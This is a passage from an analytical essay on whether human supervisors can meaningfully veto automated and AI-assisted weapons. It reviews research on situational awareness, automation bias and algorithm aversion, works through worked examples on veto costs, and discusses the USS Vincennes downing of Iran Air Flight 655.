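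Endsley and Kiris found that participants with low situational awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept, and it was smaller under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Participants still perceived the basic facts, and the loss was mainly in comprehension. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. The participants were students with no second task, so competing work cannot explain the result.

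Wilson and colleagues point out that the "loop" in this research is mainly one of information, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A person who is "on the loop", and so able to intervene, can therefore still be "out of the loop" because they don't know enough about what the system is doing.

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results vary. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for a trade-off in which more automation improves results when the automation works but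 worsens them when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and calculated how each measure correlated with that ranking. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
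| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages support the trade-off, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers could use only the order of the results and whether the differences were statistically significant. The correlations therefore do not measure how much awareness people lost. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

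The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also chose or recommended the action. In these, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although not all six measured this. Choosing an action seems to help people keep the situation in mind, and they lose this benefit when the machine chooses. A network that classifies aircraft only analyses information, but a supervised weapon goes well beyond that by also selecting the target and firing.

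Like the driving studies, the meta-analysis covers a situation that is harder than supervising a weapon in one way and easier in another. It measured performance after a failure by how well people did the whole task by hand once the automation had broken down completely. Doing the whole task by hand is harder than pressing a stop button, but a complete breakdown is easier to notice than one wrong label.

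Few experiments compare approval with veto directly. In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper reported one in which 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved the computer's proposals, or could only veto them. The computer's advice was always correct for half of the participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the other half, and nobody knew in advance which group they were in. Participants performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or veto. Their ratings of their own awareness, workload and trust were less consistent and depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the advice. The experiment is therefore evidence that approval improves performance, but it does not establish that approval does so by preserving awareness.

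*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) describes another experiment, which compared two levels of automation in a weapon-release task. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the fully automated version, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots who kept the release decision responded faster on a monitoring task. On performance grounds alone, the paper recommends leaving that decision with the pilot.

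In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, operators' strategies hardly changed with the level of automation when the workload was low. Operators with the veto version tended to perform worse, particularly when they had to replan often, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The results of the three experiments lean towards approval over veto, but they come from small samples in simulators.

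### The dispute over professional operators

If the trade-off mainly affects students doing unfamiliar tasks, it may not apply to an experienced air-defence crew. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested it on eight crews of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out procedures with a computerised system at four degrees of automation, including a manual version, and in each scenario a pressure-relief valve failed to close. Awareness rose with automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure.

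Jamieson and Skraaning already had theoretical reasons for doubt. In an earlier paper, they argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot predict the behaviour of one from experiments on the other. On this view, a laboratory average is no basis for designing a control room or, presumably, a missile battery.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working, so the crews never faced the automation failure that the prediction concerns. The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. The study also did not measure routine performance,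 so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address the criticism that they had too little data, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94 per cent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Automation still made no significant difference to response time or task performance.

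The argument resumed in 2024. Defenders of the trade-off added that crews who had met one stuck valve would expect another, and that a questionnaire at the end of a scenario measures what people have worked out by then, perhaps too late. They also argued that the effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that do not find it do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews had not simply learned the solution, since some never found it and others found it in one scenario but were slow to apply it in the next. They also argued that most laboratory studies test an unrealistic failure in which the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed on bad data from a faulty sensor.

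Other evidence is also mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between individuals at the highest level of automation. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant improved performance and lowered workload but reduced awareness. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether supervising a car that steers and brakes itself reduces workload and whether drivers look away from the road more.

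Accident records partly support the critics' concern, since the people involved were experienced. Endsley's review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 found problems with awareness in 88 per cent of those associated with human error. But investigators judge awareness knowing how the flight ended, and accident files leave out the flights on which a crew noticed the problem in time. The figure shows that professionals can lose awareness with fatal results, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how much of the loss automation causes.

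The critics' third premise therefore describes a real tendency, but not one that holds in every case. The nuclear simulator result is also less reassuring when applied to weapons. The procedure system helped the crews deal with a fault in the plant, and they could see evidence of the stuck valve on their instruments. In a targeting network, the software that proposes an attack usually also supplies the information the supervisor uses to judge it, so a supervisor who studies the display more closely may still miss a false label.

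### What fused data and machine learning add

The operators Bainbridge described could often trace a reading to a particular instrument. A modern targeting network fuses reports from many sensors into one estimate for each track. This gives the supervisor fewer separate signals to follow, which helps because information overload is one of ten challenges that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list for people who supervise networked forces. But fusion can also hide where the evidence came from.

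Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft is equally likely to be hostile or civilian. Three reports call it hostile, and each such report is four times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a civilian one. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is hostile are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If all three repeat the same radar's judgement, they count as one piece of evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80 per cent. Software that treats the copies as independent will still display 98 per cent. Even an alert supervisor cannot discover the error from that figure alone, but they might ask for a second look if they could see that all three reports came from a single radar.

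A single score also doesn't show when sensors disagree. A track may score 70 per cent because every sensor has a poor view of it, or because one sensor strongly indicates a missile while another strongly indicates an airliner. In the first case, a few more seconds of data may be enough to identify the track. In the second, one of the sensors is probably wrong, and waiting may not help. The supervisor needs to respond differently in each case but can't tell from the score which one it is.

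Machine learning makes the confidence score harder to interpret. When a trained classifier meets something unlike its training examples, such as an unfamiliar drone, an unusual decoy or a radar picture distorted by jamming, it may be wrong and still display 95 per cent confidence. An experienced operator of older rule-based software could learn which situations caused errors, such as a flight path that tended to trigger a false label, but a learned model's errors may follow no pattern that a person can recognise.

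Systems that continue to learn in service pose a further difficulty, which Puscas (2022) describes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Operators build a mental model of how a system behaves, and that model goes out of date when the system changes. A crew trained last year may have learned how an earlier version of the software behaved. Puscas favours interfaces that reveal more of the system's reasoning but warns that they add complexity that can itself weaken human control. The supervisor has to read each explanation in the time available for the decision.

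Loss of awareness and opaque software can reinforce each other. Passive supervisors form fewer expectations of their own, so they have less to compare the machine's output against. If the software also doesn't show the evidence behind its output, they have neither an independent view of the aircraft nor a way to check the output.

### Understanding every track or recognising the system's limits

Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether an automatic controller is following its rules correctly, because engineers install the controller to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. At most, the operator can monitor "at some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The alternative was for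 the controller to use methods and a speed that the operator could follow, even if this was technically less efficient.

A meta-level supervisor of a weapon would check whether the system is still operating in the conditions for which it was designed and tested. The supervisor would watch for jamming, a failed radar, civilian traffic on a new route, or a sudden rise in the number of hostile labels. This is more manageable than assessing twenty tracks at once because it requires only a few facts about the whole situation, many of which change over minutes, and the supervisor can suspend automatic fire before the next engagement begins. The supervisor may also have information the software lacks, such as a telephone report that an airport has reopened. Puscas similarly argues for keeping a supervisor even when commanders have restricted a weapon in advance, because events on the ground may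 invalidate the assumptions behind the plan.

The approach depends on somebody knowing where the limits are. Engineers can write them down for a gun that fires at anything approaching a ship above a certain speed. For a learned classifier, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar conditions may be unknown until it starts making errors. Software can raise an alarm when the classifier's inputs look unlike its training data, but then the supervisor relies on a second machine to detect the failures of the first, which is Bainbridge's problem of the faulty alarm again. People are also bad at vigilance tasks such as watching for a rare departure from normal conditions.

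This kind of supervision also misses isolated mistakes in ordinary conditions. The airliner near the air base may have a broken radio on a clear evening, with every radar working and no jamming. A supervisor who checks only whether the system is within its limits will conclude that it is, and the interceptor will launch. Somebody must understand that particular track to save the aircraft. A crew might manage this by closely watching only the tracks where a mistake would be worst, such as unidentified aircraft near a civil route, and leaving obvious incoming rockets to the machine. Like the exemption from the five-second rule, this would fail if the software mistook an airliner for a rocket.

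## Whether operators trust the machine too much or too little

A supervisor who has enough time and understands the situation may still let a wrong attack proceed because the machine is usually right. The critics' fourth premise is that working with a reliable system builds trust that suppresses doubt. Experiments give this premise mixed support. Civilians have abandoned correct judgements because a machine disagreed with them at random, but Israeli military personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when the intelligence came from a machine than from a person.

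### Over-reliance, aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when an analyst approves a strike on a bus because software has labelled it a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an operator overlooks a drone that the software has discarded as a bird. Complacency is the closely related habit of checking the machine too rarely because one expects it to be right. It can go on for months without harm, until the machine makes a mistake.

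A missed veto resembles both an error of commission, because the machine has proposed a wrong attack, and an error of omission, because the supervisor does nothing.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative, often their own judgement. An averse supervisor vetoes attacks that should go ahead, which in missile defence can be as deadly as failing to veto a wrong one. A supervisor with calibrated trust avoids both failings by relying on the machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. The right level of trust varies, because the same system may be excellent against rockets over a desert but poor at telling aircraft apart near an airport.

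In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give two reasons why people over-rely on machines. One is that people save mental effort where they can, and accepting a machine's answer takes less effort than working one out. The other, which they call moral buffering, is that people who defer to a machine can share the blame with it if things go wrong. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interface design also contributes to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots.

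### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but each one is harder for its supervisor to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

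A calculation with invented numbers suggests why supervisors may get worse at catching errors as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 engagements per shift. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error per shift is 88 per cent, so the supervisor regularly gets a reminder to check. If the system is right 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and errors come on average ten shifts apart. Between errors, every check confirms that the machine was right, and the supervisor gets almost no practice in recognising mistakes.

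A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that errs in 1 per cent of engagements still has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 300 engagements. And supervisors may never hear about some errors, because nobody on the ground can establish who was in a destroyed vehicle.

Average accuracy can be high even when a system performs poorly in the cases that matter most. Suppose a system labels 99.6 per cent of ordinary tracks correctly but only 70 per cent of unusual ones, such as airliners with broken radios, and that unusual tracks make up 2 per cent of the total. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, yet about 60 per cent of its errors involve unusual tracks. A supervisor who trusts every label equally will trust the system about the right amount overall, but far too much when it labels an airliner with a broken radio. Deferring to the machine may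 be sensible for most tracks, so the supervisor needs a way to identify the exceptions.

### Experiments with civilians

Some of the earliest work on weapons concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, warned that decision aids for urgent tasks such as redirecting these missiles could produce automation bias. Tests of a simple aid for this task had suggested that danger, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

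Time pressure is one suspected cause of too much trust. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. The planners used it significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using a tool more often under pressure can be reasonable, so the result gives only limited support to the idea that urgency makes people uncritical.

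Evidence of over-reliance comes from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants that they were helping to fly an armed drone over 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. At each destination, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

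| Result | Experiment 1: 135 students | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the person's first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. People still reversed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, so the robot's human appearance was not the main cause of the trust. Participants were more likely to change their answers when they had been unsure. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 among those who reversed their answers and 66 among those who kept them.

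Participants in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues never learned whether an answer had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task well above their own. Because they believed the robot was more accurate, they had good reason to follow it, and their mistake was in believing that. The experiments also found that people were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. This is mildly encouraging for weapons supervision, since it suggests that a supervisor who has already recognised an airliner may hold on to that view when the machine disagrees.

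*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a far larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of these features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

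Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The robot experiments reported much higher reversal rates, but they counted only disagreements. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so if people seldom switched when the adviser agreed with them, they must have switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

The probability of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least AI background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much and experts judge it more soberly. Switching after AI advice also varied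 with skill at the task, from 18 per cent of the time among people who got every practice round right to more than 25 per cent among those who got none right.

Half of the advice was correct, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake. The stronger evidence that knowledgeable people showed better judgement comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected an error, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

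### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier nine-country survey, all of whom had attended university. Their main test used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and the public in 45.1 per cent, a negligible difference.

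Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less need of advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A difference remained in a statistical model that allowed for practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, with cadets following 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations and the public 18.2 per cent. But AI background did not predict who made the error in that model, which counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them.

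The study did not compare cadets before and after training, or trained cadets with untrained ones. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence. In the same article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The 44 per cent figure for rejected advice needs even more caution. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and about four ninths of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 524 of the easier rounds should have included it. The paper's total is 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI repeated the cadet's own answer. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the figure greatly overstates the cadets' aversion to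 AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Someone supervising a machine is right to give weight to testing, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A supervisor who relies on a certificate of testing needs to know whether the tests covered the conditions in which the machine is being used.

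### Israeli personnel and the effect of explanations

In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a task much closer to actual targeting. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

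*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the assumption of automatic deference so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

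The result is strong evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence about whether they approve too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of proposed strikes deserve approval, and that personnel approve 85 per cent of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 75 per cent of those proposed by the machine. They would be warier of the machine than of their colleagues but would still approve too many strikes from both. A preference for human analysts is a bias only if the machine is at least as reliable as they are, which a comparison of approval rates cannot establish.

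When participants received more detailed information about a proposed strike, the gap between the human and the machine source disappeared. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, these explanations also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations. This suggests that participants were averse to the machine partly because they did not know what its recommendations were based on.

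Whether it is better for operators to be less averse to the machine depends on which strikes they become willing to approve. If an explanation raises approval of sound and unsound recommendations equally, operators trust the machine more but are no better at catching its errors. An explanation is useful to a supervisor only if it helps them tell wrong recommendations from right ones, for example by showing that an identification rests on a single old photograph.

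The National Intelligence University (2023), a US government institution, reports a controlled experiment in which experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were easier to explain. Self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms, while people who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

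What people say about a machine may also differ from how they act on its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants considered ethical military decisions with advice from a robot or a human. Several doubted that software could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody reported following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. They may have judged independently, or the advice may have swayed them and they found reasons for it afterwards.

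### Australian trainee officers

In the Australian Army's experiments, participants showed neither deference to the machine nor measurable aversion to it. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had trainee officers watch clips of about 20 seconds each through the camera of a remotely operated gun and decide whether to shoot. In each clip, a person approached friendly troops and eventually produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The screen displayed a correct AI label in a third of the clips, an incorrect one in another third and none in the rest.

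The labels did not significantly affect whether the 54 participants decided correctly. The researchers suspected the video was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 other trainees. The labels still had no significant effect, although more participants said the labels had influenced them.

The participants ignored the machine but still made mistakes. In the researchers' statistical model, when a clear clip was wrongly labelled, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent if a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32 per cent if the same person carried the camera, which had an unusual shape. Most participants would therefore have shot someone holding a camera, and the model suggests that a correct label would have made hardly any difference. Participants also remained overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong. A supervisor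 this overconfident might override a machine that had identified the object correctly.

Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The labels were wrong half the time, which made them useless, so it was sensible to disregard them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the participants' reaction as a sign of how fragile trust in AI can be, but it is weak evidence of how people would treat a system that is right 99 times in 100.

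Experiments this small also cannot rule out a moderate effect. In the blurred clips with the rifle or camera, the model's estimate of correct decisions in one type of scene was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. This gap is large and strange, but with 27 participants it could easily be chance. In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, members of the team warn that it would be "too hasty a conclusion" to infer that such tools will have no effect in real operations.

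### What these results reveal about a veto

The experiments differ widely in whom they tested, but they all leave out several of the same conditions of supervising a weapon.

| Study | Time and repetition | Stakes | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Brief images, then no deadline; 12 trials | Simulated killing | Revise their own answer, then fire or withdraw |
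| Horowitz and Kahn | 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft; 10 rounds | None | Revise their own answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | Same task; about 12 minutes in all for cadets | A small course bonus for taking part | Revise their own answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | An experimental survey, not a long operation | Simulated strikes | Approve a strike or refuse |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Clips of about 20 seconds; 12 clips | Simulated shooting | Shoot or hold fire |

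None of these studies required participants to stop an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead. The small drone experiments that did include a veto measured overall performance or waiting times rather than how often people caught a wrong attack.

In three of the five studies, participants also chose an answer before they received the machine's. A supervisor usually sees the machine's label first and may adopt it without noticing that they have deferred to it. The robot experiments could therefore understate the danger for a weapons crew, even though their participants were untrained and could not judge the robot's reliability.

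Time pressure was mild or absent. The 7 and 10 seconds in the aircraft task applied to the first identification, not specifically to the decision about the advice, and some of the Australian trainees found the clips so slow that they felt no urgency. The sessions were too short for fatigue to matter. Nobody had to fear being killed by a missile they had failed to stop, or having to explain a needless veto to a commander. These pressures could make operators either more or less likely to defer to the system. A crew under fire has a strong motive to let it shoot, while an operator who has recently seen it hit a friendly aircraft may be quick to stop it.

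The biggest difference is how often the machine was wrong. In the robot, aircraft and Australian experiments, its advice was right about half the time. Researchers choose such rates because they need many errors to study in a short session. But the critics assume a machine that is nearly always right, which people come to trust over hundreds of correct engagements. Experiments with random advice can show that people sometimes defer to a machine without good reason, or that they resist it, but not how trust develops with experience of a good system.

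### Wary in a survey, deferential on a long shift

The Israeli findings seem to conflict with reports from Gaza of officers approving AI-generated targets in seconds, but both could be accurate. A survey presents each strike as a decision that deserves attention. In a long operation, the same person may face hundreds of proposals and find that checking them takes effort and rarely changes anything, so even someone who distrusts AI on principle may stop checking. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from individual bias. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice with the Patriot favoured the automatic settings.

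The same reluctance could lead an officer to prevent an attack or allow it, depending on what the system does by default. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An uneasy officer can avoid responsibility by withholding approval when the system requires it, but if the officer has only a veto, doing nothing lets the attack go ahead. An officer who declines to approve a doubtful strike in a survey might therefore fail to stop the same strike on a supervised system, without trusting the machine any more.

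This is still a conjecture, but an experiment could test it. Researchers would first give trained crews a survey like the Israeli one to measure their aversion to machine advice. The crews would then supervise a realistic simulated system on full shifts for two weeks. Half would have to approve each engagement, and half could only veto. Within each half, the system would be wrong in 1 per cent of engagements for some crews and 10 per cent for others. Crews would learn the outcomes of only some engagements, as in real operations. Some crews would also see the evidence behind each identification, so that researchers could test whether explanations help people catch errors or merely make them more willing to agree.

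The experiment would have to be large because errors would be rare. If 40 crews using the more reliable system each handled 1,000 engagements, the system would make 10 errors per crew and 400 in total, enough to compare the first week with the second. Researchers would need to count both the wrong attacks that crews stopped and the correct ones they stopped by mistake, because a crew that vetoed more of everything would catch more errors without being any better at recognising them.

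If crews that were wary in the survey caught clearly fewer errors in the second week than in the first, and also vetoed fewer correct attacks, they would have come to defer more to the machine despite their initial wariness, and the critics' fourth premise would hold even for soldiers who say they distrust machines. If they kept catching errors at the same rate, the premise would fail for people like them, at least over two weeks. If only the crews with a veto caught fewer errors, that would mean the default at launch matters more than how much people trust the machine.

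## Whether a timely veto improves the outcome

The power to stop attacks improves the outcome only if the supervisor stops the right ones often enough. A supervisor who has enough time, understands the situation and is willing to doubt the machine can stop a wrong attack, but will sometimes also stop attacks that should have gone ahead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts the harm from an incorrect intervention as a risk alongside the harm from inaction.

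### Correct vetoes, false vetoes and missed errors

A veto is correct if it stops a wrong attack, and false if it stops one that should have gone ahead. A missed error is a wrong attack that the supervisor lets through. In an invented example, a system plans 1,000 attacks, of which 10 are wrong. The supervisor stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones.

| Planned engagements | Supervisor stops | Supervisor lets through |
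|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong | 8 correct vetoes | 2 missed errors |
| 990 right | 49.5 false vetoes | 940.5 justified attacks |

Only 8 of the 57.5 vetoes, about 14 per cent, are correct. The supervisor cuts the number of wrongful attacks from 10 to 2 but raises the total number of mistakes from 10 to 51.5. The vetoes improve the outcome overall if a wrongful attack is more than 49.5 / 8, or about 6.2, times as bad as a wrongly stopped attack, counting deaths, military losses and whatever else the commander has reason to care about.

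A commander who reviews only the vetoes will find that about six in seven were mistaken and may decide that the supervisor is a nuisance, even if the supervisor is saving many lives. The supervisor may reach the same conclusion and stop vetoing attacks.

The break-even figure depends on the machine as well as the person:

*break-even cost ratio = (share of right attacks stopped / share of wrong attacks stopped) × (right attacks / wrong attacks)*

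If engineers reduce the machine's errors from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the supervisor's rates stay the same, the number of right attacks stopped for each wrong one stopped rises from 6.2 to about 62. A supervisor who was worth having with the old system may therefore do more harm than good with the new one. Reducing false vetoes would help more than catching more of the wrong attacks. At the original error rate, if the supervisor caught every wrong attack but still stopped 5 per cent of the right ones, the ratio would fall only to about 5. If the supervisor still caught 80 per cent of the wrong attacks but stopped only 1 per cent of the right ones, it would fall to 1.2.

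### When to stop a single attack

For one engagement, let *p* be the probability that the attack is wrong. Letting it go ahead has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a wrongful attack. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false veto. The supervisor should therefore stop the attack when

*p > cost of a false veto / (cost of a false veto + cost of a wrongful attack)*

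If a wrongful attack is 6.2 times as bad as a false veto, the threshold is 1 / 7.2, or about 14 per cent. The share of correct vetoes in the example is the same, so at that ratio the supervisor's vetoes do as much good as harm.

Suppose a ship's system is about to fire at what appears to be an incoming missile, far from any air route. Firing by mistake would probably destroy a drone, while vetoing by mistake could let a missile hit the ship. If the mistaken veto would be 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 20/21, so the supervisor should veto only when at least 95 per cent sure that firing is a mistake.

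Now suppose a drone is about to attack a suspected military vehicle in a town. A wrongful attack may kill a family, while a false veto may delay the attack by only a few minutes, because the drone can keep following the vehicle. If the wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as the false veto, the threshold for a veto falls to 1 / 21, or about 5 per cent. A supervisor who sees a 30 per cent chance that an attack is wrongful should therefore stop the drone but let the ship fire.

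But the harm from a wrong decision depends on more than whether the target is labelled a "missile" or a "vehicle". A false veto does much more harm if the vehicle is about to launch rockets. If the ship's target could be an airliner, a wrongful attack might be as bad as losing the ship, and the threshold would drop to around 50 per cent. No one can work out these harms with a missile seconds away, so a commander has to weigh them beforehand.

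### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on military automation often cite the case as an example of people doing worse than their machine. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes from detection to impact in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

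The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One operator on the ship labelled the new track "unknown-assumed enemy". Another operator briefly picked up a military radio code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his device set to query the area around the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's crew had a timetable of civil flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's warnings.

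The captain had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because his ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Then another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a steady climb. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

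Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official record doesn't support that description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system recorded a climb and a code that airliners use, but military aircraft can send the same code.

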